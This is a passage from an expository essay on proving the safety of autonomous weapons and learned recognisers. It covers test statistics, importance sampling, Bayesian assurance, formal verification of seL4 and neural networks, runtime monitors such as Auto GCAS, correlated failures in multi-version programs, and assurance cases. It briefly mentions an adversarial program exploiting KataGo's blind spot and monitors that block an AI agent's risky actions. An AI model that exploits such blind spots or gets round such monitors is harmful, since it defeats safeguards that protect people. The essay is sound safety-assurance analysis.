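All these calculations assume that the trials have the same mix of conditions as real use, known as the operational profile. Suppose a gun fails once in ten million engagements in clear weather and once in 10,000 in fog. If one test in 1,000 takes place in fog, the overall failure rate in testing is about one in five million. In a campaign with fog in one engagement out of five, the rate is about one in 50,000, a hundred times higher.

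Patriot's operational profile in 2003 differed sharply from the one it was designed for. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's automatic operation, and its crews' training to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. A test with 1,000 missiles and 1,000 friendly aircraft would have given Patriot plenty of chances to miss a missile, but would have included far too few friendly aircraft to reveal a rare error in identifying them.

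The bound also assumes that trials are independent, but trials on the same day share weather, crew and location. Suppose a gun always fails in a kind of haze that occurs on one day in 200. Testers run three million trials over 30 days, 100,000 each day. The chance that none of those days has the haze is 0.995³⁰, or 86 percent. The testers will probably see no failures and claim a failure rate below one in a million, although the gun will fail in one engagement in 200. For this fault they have only 30 independent trials, and they would need about 600 days to be 95 percent sure of testing in the haze.

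Even in civilian systems, treating decisions as independent is an approximation. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) notes that successive decisions by a car's safety software may depend on one another, since the car faces nearly the same situation a moment later. Similarly, if an air-defence system makes ten decisions a second about one approaching jet, those decisions are not ten independent tests of whether it can recognise the jet.

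Software also has to stay the same during the trials and afterwards, though armies change it often, especially during a war.

Finally, the bound assumes an opponent who does not search for weaknesses. Random trials measure how often a system happens to meet a case it handles badly, but an enemy who finds such a case can create it repeatedly, as the program trained to beat KataGo did. Harm caused this way counts as an attack, so even a well-supported accident rate does not cover it. An enemy can also raise the accident rate without meaning to. If hostile drones start to fly low along a valley to hide from radar, a gun may have to tell them apart from friendly helicopters that fly there for the same reason.

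### What an update does to old evidence

Suppose a gun has completed three million trials without a failure, and a programmer then corrects a small fault in the code for its display. Those trials tested the old program. They are still evidence about the new one if the correction changed nothing else, but they cannot show whether it did.

A small doubt about the correction can outweigh all the earlier evidence. If there is a 1 percent chance that it introduced a fault that makes the gun fail once in 1,000 engagements, it adds

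0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

to the expected failure rate. That is one in 100,000, ten times the rate that the three million trials had ruled out. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the damage from a bad correction has no upper limit, because a program that almost never failed might now fail every time. The partial correction to Patriot's clock, if Skeel was right about it, did this kind of damage.

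Testers may not have to repeat all three million trials. A fault that causes one failure in 1,000 engagements has a 99 percent chance of appearing within 5,000 trials. If the new version completes 5,000 trials without failing, the expected increase in the failure rate from such a fault drops below one in ten million. This saving depends on the 1 percent figure, which engineers might be able to defend for a two-line change to a display that runs on a separate computer. Retraining a recogniser can alter all of its weights, so nobody can identify which behaviour stayed the same. Until testers have better evidence, they should treat a retrained model as a new one.

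Correcting faults also improves the software less over time, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini report that in tests of a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite evidence that some large systems reach a point where another correction is as likely to make the software worse as better.

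### Simulations that search for rare failures

Engineers can search for failures that are too rare to find by chance. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search in the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while sensor errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

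With random sensor errors, the truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs, which rules out a collision rate above about one in 670. A program that learns by trial and error which sensor errors cause a crash then produced collisions in 94.6 percent of 300 runs. Another method, which looks for varied and more likely errors, produced nine collisions in 300 runs. The truck could not have braked in time in four of them, and the researchers blamed the driving software for the other five.

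These percentages are not failure rates, because the search chose bad sensor readings on purpose. To turn such a search into a rate, engineers use importance sampling. They simulate dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, then give each result a smaller weight:

weight of a run = (how often its conditions occur in use) / (how often they occur in the simulation)

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs divided by the total number of runs. Suppose thick fog occurs in one engagement out of 100,000, and a gun fails in half of those engagements. Its true failure rate is one in 200,000, so 1,000 ordinary runs would almost certainly include no failures. If engineers put fog in half of 1,000 simulated runs, the gun fails about 250 times. Each failed run has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002, which is the real probability of fog divided by its probability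 in the simulation. The estimate is then 250 × 0.00002 / 1,000, or one in 200,000.

This saves a great deal of testing, but the engineers had to know that fog was the problem and how often it occurs. If the gun also fails in sandstorms and the simulation never includes one, the estimate leaves those failures out. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to harmful outputs from language models, describes a related danger. When the simulation rarely produces some kinds of failure that matter in real use, the few that appear get huge weights, and the estimate can become useless.

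Published methods for estimating the probability of rare failures work well when the failure conditions are defined mathematically. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports accurate estimates of failure probabilities from one in 100 to one in 100,000 in numerical examples. Few military engineers could define the conditions under which their systems become dangerous this exactly.

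The simulator's realism also limits what tests can show. Warner and colleagues assumed a pattern of errors that a sensor meeting its specification should not exceed, rather than measuring the truck's real sensor errors, and they did not examine how the simulation differed from reality. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but such tests still leave doubt about whether the simulator and the program that judges the results are right.

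Searching for failures is therefore much better at proving that a system is unsafe than that it is safe. After Warner and colleagues found a pattern of sensor errors that caused collisions, they could reproduce the crash in similar traffic, which gives developers something specific to correct. If a search finds nothing, the system may still have failures that the search missed.

### Starting from what engineers already know

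The three-million figure leaves out evidence from a system's design and from earlier tests of its parts. Bayesian methods use this evidence to set a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then update those probabilities after each trial. When the data contain few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, and an assessor can easily choose one that is more optimistic than the evidence justifies.

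Zhao and colleagues use a more cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a belief that she can defend, such as "I am 90 percent sure that the failure rate is below one in ten million." The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. If θ is her starting confidence that the rate is at most ε, and she wants to show that it is at most b, then after n clean trials her confidence is at least

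θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

The table applies this formula with ε at one in ten million and b at one in a million.

| Starting confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10 million | Clean trials for 95% confidence that it is below 1 in a million |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 95% | None |

Good evidence from before the trials can reduce the number of trials needed by almost three quarters, but a weak starting belief doesn't reduce it. In the last row, the assessor was already sure enough before the first trial, so whether her conclusion is justified depends entirely on whether she had good reason to be sure.

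For a small rule-based program, that reason could come from a simple design and careful checking of the code, but it is harder to justify for a learned component. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) assumes that driving software cannot be free of faults, because it relies on imperfect machine learning for a complex task. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the starting belief on simpler safety subsystems that can stop the car without machine learning. A weapon could have a similar subsystem that stops it from firing, but stopping in the middle of an attack, unlike stopping on a road, can also be deadly.

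### Service records

Use in the field produces far more data than a test range, and under real conditions, but it is hard to decide how much a clean record in one place should count in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates this for a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. It assumes that an assessor is initially 80 percent confident in the car and 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Under those assumptions, a thousand clean winter traffic scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones.

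More winter driving could raise the assessor's confidence only so far. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure and no winter evidence, the assessor was 84.4 percent confident that the car failed in less than one scenario per 1,000. With 1,000 winter scenarios as well, confidence rose to 89.9 percent but was levelling off, because winter driving could not show whether summer was no worse than winter.

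The example is also favourable, because summer driving is probably easier and the car's software stayed the same. The researchers also count software updates and retraining as changes of context, but leave them to future work. An army that moves a gun to a snowier base could not start from the belief that the new base is no more dangerous.

Service records also need to show what kind of error occurred. Salako and Muhammad studied software that decides whether to override a car's planned movement. If its records list errors without separating needless interventions from missed dangers, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to interpret the data cautiously. It can also be hard to tell whether an intervention was needed. When a car brakes and no collision follows, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened if it had kept going. Similarly, an air-defence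 crew that destroys an object may never learn whether it was a threat.

### Fielding a few at a time

An army can also field a system in small numbers and add more only as its record of use without failure grows. Salako and Muhammad describe a method for self-driving cars, developed by Peter Bishop and colleagues, that ties each stage of deployment to a cautious prediction of failure-free operation over a limited period. The aim is to keep the risk small while the evidence is weak.

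Suppose a gun has a fault that makes it fire at a friendly aircraft once in 1,000 engagements. Each gun has one engagement a day, and after an accident the army needs a week to find the cause and switch off every gun. With 1,000 guns in service, the first accident will come after about a day, and an average of seven more will follow during the week it takes to switch off the guns. With 20 guns, the first will come after about 50 days, and an average of 0.14 more will follow.

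Staging does not prevent the first accident, and it collects evidence slowly. Twenty guns need 150 days to complete 3,000 engagements, enough to rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000. If the army then fields 200 guns for another 150 days, it can rule out a rate above about one in 11,000. Ruling out a rate above one in a million this way would take thousands of guns and several more stages, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

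Staged fielding works only if later stages resemble earlier ones, somebody notices each failure, and the army can accept the first accident. It might accept the loss of a small drone, but not of an airliner. Staging also helps little if a weapon is hardly used until a war begins. Patriot's encounters with friendly aircraft in 2003 happened within about 30 days of fighting, so a commander could not have waited for experience with 20 batteries before deploying the other 40. An army that relies on staged fielding should therefore decide in peacetime which restrictions will apply if war starts during an early stage, such as firing automatically only in areas that friendly aircraft have been told to avoid.

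## Proofs, runtime limits and backups

An army that cannot run three million trials has other ways to gain confidence in a weapon. Engineers can prove that code obeys a rule on every possible input, install a simple program that blocks dangerous actions, or run several programs and compare their answers. They can then set out the evidence in a structured argument. These methods need fewer trials, but each depends on assumptions that somebody has to check.

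### Proofs about code

Suppose the program that controls an air-base gun has three rules. It holds fire if an object sends a friendly reply. It also holds fire if the object sends no friendly reply and flies at 200 metres per second or less. Otherwise, it fires. An engineer can prove, without any trials, that the gun never fires at an object that sends a friendly reply. The program reaches the firing rule only when there was no friendly reply, so the claim holds at every speed.

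Formal verification extends this reasoning to real software. Engineers write a specification in mathematical notation and prove that everything the code can do satisfies it. A separate program checks each step of the proof. Testing every input would establish the same thing, but a program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take 585 years.

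The proof about the gun is correct, but the gun will shoot down a friendly jet that approaches at 250 metres per second with a dead transponder. A proof can rule out software failure in the narrow sense without ruling it out in the broad sense.

The best-known military trial of the method used seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs may use which parts of the computer. A microkernel contains only the most basic functions, so it is small enough to prove things about. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by some of its developers, describes the main results. They proved that the code does only what its specification predicts. They also proved that, in a suitably configured system, no program can gain access rights beyond those its designers planned, or change data or read another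 program's data without permission.

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, tested this approach in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). The test vehicles included Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013, professional hackers working for DARPA broke into its original software and could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

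Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the software of the mission computer, which handles the camera and communication with the ground. They first moved it all into a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on top of seL4. This added no protection by itself, but it let them split the software into separate compartments with only a few limited connections between them. They rewrote the most critical parts, including encryption and mission management, in a language that rules out some common errors. The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux, where they expected faults to remain.

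In February 2017 the helicopter flew itself around hills near Mesa, Arizona, while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The hackers had all the code and full control of the camera's compartment. They compromised some subsystems but could not affect the flight. According to the developers' article, a safety pilot never touched the controls. DARPA (2025) reports that two test pilots were on board and noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

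HACMS dealt with attacks, but the same walls also contain accidents. If the camera software crashes or writes to the wrong part of memory by mistake, the fault stays in that software's compartment. The walls do not stop the camera software from sending a wrong answer through its permitted connection. The mission manager checks the data it receives, and such a check could reject a position that lies off the map, but it could not detect that an object labelled "launcher" is a lorry.

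The proofs also covered only a small part of the helicopter's software. The developers acknowledge that they linked their theorems to the security of the whole vehicle only by informal argument. Their proof about the program that sets up the system applied to a precise model of the program, not yet to its actual code. Like all such proofs, theirs assume that the hardware works as described, so they would not cover a failing chip like the one that caused the false missile warnings of June 1980.

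Having to state such assumptions is one of the main benefits of a proof. An engineer who tried to prove that Patriot's range gate always stays close enough to a Scud would have failed, because the clock error grows without limit. To complete the proof, she would have had to add a condition such as "the battery has run for less than 20 hours". The Army would then have had a specific time limit to give its crews, who never received one. But this would have happened only if someone had chosen to prove a claim about tracking Scuds, because a proof that the clock met its original requirement would have hidden the problem.

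### Bounds on a neural network

A learned recogniser has no rule to read, but it is still a fixed series of calculations, so engineers can work out limits on its output. Suppose a tiny network receives two pixels with brightness x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. It calculates

a = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

b = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

lead = 2a − b + 0.2

Here max(0, ...) turns negative numbers into zero, and the lead is the score for "launcher" minus the score for "lorry". The network outputs "launcher" if the lead is positive. For these two pixels, a is 0.5, b is 0.1 and the lead is 1.1.

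An engineer wants to know whether changing each pixel by up to 0.1 could alter the answer. The first pixel then lies between 0.7 and 0.9, and the second between 0.2 and 0.4. The smallest possible a is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, and the largest possible b is 0.9 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.3. The lead is therefore at least 0.6 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so no change within this limit can alter the answer.

| First pixel | Second pixel | Smallest a | Largest b | Lead is at least |
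|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

In the second row, the pixels can change by up to 0.2, and the limit of −0.1 is inconclusive. The calculation is too pessimistic because it combines the smallest a, which requires a dark first pixel, with the largest b, which requires a bright one. The last two rows split the first pixel's range in half. The lead is positive in both halves, which proves the answer for the whole range. Splitting also makes large networks hard to check, since each split can double the number of cases, and 50 splits could produce about a quadrillion.

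Researchers compare tools for such proofs in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the networks entered ranged from about 100 adjustable values to 138 million. The best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent, proving the required property in 1,982 cases and finding an input that violated it in 1,182. Network size alone is a poor measure of what a tool can prove, because some problems for the network with 138 million values allow a change to only one pixel.

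The competition's oldest military-style problem is ACAS Xu, which concerns avoiding collisions, not weapons. Its 45 neural networks advise an aircraft which way to turn when another comes close. Each has only 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the two aircraft. When researchers first tried to verify these networks, some problems took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems, each within a limit of about two minutes. They proved 139 properties and refuted 47.

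Engineers can write a rule for such a network in terms of distances and speeds, but they cannot write a formula that describes every picture of a missile launcher. For image recognisers, they therefore usually prove the weaker claim that small changes to one particular picture do not alter its label. The table gives results for networks that researchers had specially trained to make such proofs possible. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white), so a change of 8/255 is about 3 percent of the range.

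| Set of small test photographs | Largest change to each pixel | Correct labels | Correct labels that no such change can alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 84% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57% | 35% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41% | 28% |

One set of test problems for verification tools concerns an indoor robot's camera that moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a tiny fraction of a degree. The best tools proved that the image's label stayed the same in 93 of 100 cases. A drone's camera moves much further between two frames, and snow or fog changes an image far more than these small movements do.

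Some researchers try to cover more realistic changes by attaching a second network that distorts images. In one set of 72 problems, this network slants handwritten digits. Several tools proved in 64 of the problems that the recogniser coped with every distortion within the limits. Engineers could try the same with a network that adds fog, but their proof would cover only artificial fog, and they would still need field trials to find out how closely it resembled real fog.

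A stable answer can also be wrong. If a recogniser has learned to associate sand with launchers, it may label a lorry on sand as a launcher and keep that label when the pixels change slightly. A proof would still correctly show that the label is stable.

The tools themselves contain errors. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that the organisers classed as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample, though the winning tool did so only once. One difficulty is that many tools reason about exact numbers, while the computer that runs the network rounds them, as Patriot's did. Ladner and colleagues hope the competition will eventually require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

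### Handing control to a simpler program

Engineers can also limit what a complex controller can do instead of proving it correct. The controller proposes an action, and a runtime monitor predicts the state that action would lead to. If a simple, well-tested controller could still recover from that state, the monitor allows the action. If not, the simple controller takes over until the danger has passed. Engineers then need the strongest evidence only for the monitor and the simple controller, regardless of what the complex one contains.

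The US Air Force has used a system of this kind on its F-16 fighters for more than a decade. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is rule-based and supervises the pilot, who takes the place of the complex controller. It runs in the background and, if the jet is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

The timing can be worked out roughly. Suppose a jet dives at speed v and angle θ, takes t seconds to roll level, and then pulls up with a force of n times gravity. During the pull-up it follows a curve close to a circle, so

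height needed = v · t · sin θ + v²(1 − cos θ) / (g(n − 1))

where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. At 250 metres per second and 30 degrees, with one second to roll and a pull of five times gravity, the jet needs 125 + 214 metres, or about 340 metres. A monitor that acted at 300 metres would be too late. One that always acted at 1,000 metres would keep interrupting pilots who were flying low on purpose, and they would probably switch it off. These figures are an example and not the Air Force's own, but its requirements address the same problem. According to Air Combat Command, which oversees American fighter units, the system should activate only when it has to. Pilots can also override it, as Defence Blog notes.

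The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) has a good record. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 saves and 13 pilots. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a case in which a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre. The system rolled his F-16 upright and very probably saved his life. The F-35 received the system in 2019, and Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, expects it to protect more than 3,200 of those jets eventually.

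The laboratory, which helped develop Auto GCAS, also claims that the system can prevent 98 percent of the deaths that occur when a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Such crashes cause 75 percent of F-16 deaths, so the system could prevent about 74 percent of all F-16 deaths. A list of saves cannot confirm the claim. To check it, outsiders would need to know how many equipped jets hit the ground anyway and how often the system pulled up without good reason.

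A monitor can share the faults of the system it supervises. A monitor that used the same wrong weight and balance figures as the YFQ-42A's autopilot could have misjudged how much height the drone needed to recover. A kernel like seL4 can keep a fault in the complex controller from spreading to the monitor, but it cannot correct a wrong number that both use. Monitors also need maintenance, and the Air Force's testers have continued to test fixes for problems that Auto GCAS developed in service.

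### Why the ground is easier to check than a target

Auto GCAS compares the height a jet needs with the height it has. Its designers could define the danger using quantities that instruments measure, and the terrain doesn't move. To check whether a target is lawful, a program would need to determine how a building is currently being used, who is inside, and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive for the military advantage. No sensor measures these things, and the answers can change within an hour.

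The monitor would also stop being simple. A program that could recognise a hospital from the air would have to be another learned component, so engineers would have to test the monitor with the same enormous number of trials they had hoped to avoid for the weapon.

Auto GCAS also has a safe action available, because climbing is almost always better than hitting the ground. A weapon can hold fire, but while that protects civilians, it may kill a crew if the target is a real missile. Pilots also know at once when Auto GCAS has pulled up for no reason and can report it after landing, whereas a weapon's crew may never learn that they attacked the wrong building.

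Designers can still monitor measurable substitutes for lawfulness. A program can keep a drone inside a marked area, stop it after 20 minutes, lock a gun while a friendly aircraft is near, or block strikes on buildings listed as protected. The separate program that Richard and colleagues suggest to block an agent's riskier proposals works the same way.

These limits prevent only the accidents that their designers thought of, and only if the data are right. A list of protected buildings would have stopped the strike in Minab if the school had been on it. If Central Command had compiled the list from its own outdated targeting database, the monitor would have allowed the strike. A list drawn from recent satellite images or a map of schools might have blocked it.

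### Backups that fail together

Having several programs vote on each answer gives less protection when the programs make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson measured this effect in a 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

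The researchers then ran the versions on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed in about 1 percent of cases. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures would have produced only about 126. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times, when chance would have produced about two joint failures.

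We can also use the published counts to calculate how much a vote would have helped. The table gives averages over every possible choice of versions, on the assumption that a vote fails whenever two of the three programs are wrong.

| Failures per million cases | If versions failed independently | In the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 702 | 702 |
| Both of two versions | 0.4 | 13 |
| At least two of three versions | 1.1 | 37 |

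Voting would therefore have cut failures to about a nineteenth, but engineers who assumed independence would have expected a system more than 30 times as reliable as the one they got.

Some of the shared mistakes concerned simple geometry. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of the two cases. About half of the 45 faults in the programs involved two or more versions. The researchers did not think the written requirements were to blame.

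Supporters of multiple versions attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. Most of the programmers had little professional experience, the programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and the experiment covered a single problem, so engineers cannot use the result to predict how strongly failures will overlap in another system. Knight and Leveson did not conclude that backups are useless.

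Disagreement between programs can also serve as an alarm. Two programs controlled the wing flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. Around Gothenburg, Sweden, railway signals turned red when two programs disagreed. Both designs need a safe fallback, which an air-defence crew under attack may not have. Neither design raises an alarm when both programs make the same mistake.

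There is less evidence about learned components, but two results are warnings. In the experiments with the Go program KataGo, changing the type of neural network did not remove its blind spot for rings of stones. In Ladner and colleagues' report, two networks of different design learned to read German traffic signs and got about 96 and 95 percent right. On Chinese signs of the same kinds, their accuracy fell to 82 and 84 percent. Both networks would be wrong on about 3 percent of the Chinese signs if their errors were independent, and on 16 percent if the errors overlapped as much as possible. The published accuracies don't show which figure is closer, but a single change of country made both the network and its potential backup less accurate. No public test seems to count how often two military recognisers fail on the same image.

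Language models have made extra versions of ordinary programs much cheaper to produce, and people have begun experimenting with them, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). If one model writes all the versions, they may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did, but this is a guess until someone counts how often the versions fail together.

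Adding parts can also create new failures, as Sagan argued about nuclear warning systems. A backup is most useful when it gets its information in a different way, as the satellites and radars did in June 1980. A second copy of the same message software might have confirmed the false warning.

### Assurance cases

No single method covers a whole weapon, so engineers combine their evidence in an assurance case. A short one for the anti-drone gun might look like this.

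| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | At this base, in daylight and with visibility above two kilometres, the gun fires at a friendly aircraft in fewer than one engagement in 10,000. |
| Evidence | The gun made no such error in 30,000 simulated engagements. In 200 live trials, it behaved as the simulator predicted. Engineers have proved that the code of its safety lock blocks firing whenever it receives a friendly aircraft's position within ten kilometres. |
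| Argument | The simulator uses this base's own mix of aircraft and weather, and the live trials support its predictions. The lock runs on a separate computer and does not use the gun's recogniser. |
| Expiry condition | The claim lapses after six months. It lapses at once if anyone retrains the recogniser, moves the gun or finds that friendly aircraft's positions are not arriving. |

Laying out the case this way makes its weak points easier to find. A reader who knows about USS Gettysburg will ask how often the radio link loses aircraft positions, because the lock does nothing without them. The last expiry condition helps only if the crew can see that positions are missing, and Gettysburg's sailors could not see this.

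As with a software update, a small doubt about the argument can outweigh a lot of evidence. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that an error in the simulator hides a real failure rate of one in 100. That alone adds 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000, to the expected failure rate, which is five times the limit in the claim. Running the same simulator for another million engagements would not reduce it.

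A more serious criticism is that an assurance case can justify a decision already made. If a commander has promised to field the gun by June, the staff who write the case will look for reasons to call it safe. They can narrow the claim until it fits the successful trials, treat a failed trial as unrepresentative and leave out an unfavorable analysis. Every statement in the finished document may still be true. Richard and colleagues warn that claims and evidence without a sound argument to connect them create only "the appearance of assurance".

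Choosing which analysis to report can greatly increase the chance that an unsafe gun looks safe. Suppose the gun is unsafe, but the staff can analyse its trials in ten ways, each with an independent 20 percent chance of making it look safe. The chance that at least one analysis makes it look safe is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. The reclassified failures in GAO's 1988 review are a real example of such favourable reporting.

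Supporters can answer that officials would make the same decisions without an assurance case, and that a written argument gives critics something to challenge. The second point holds only if critics can read the argument and have the authority to delay the weapon. Before the trials begin, the staff can also write down the claim, the analysis and the results that would refute the claim. This makes it much harder to leave out unfavorable results afterwards, such as a trial in which the gun fires at a friendly aircraft.
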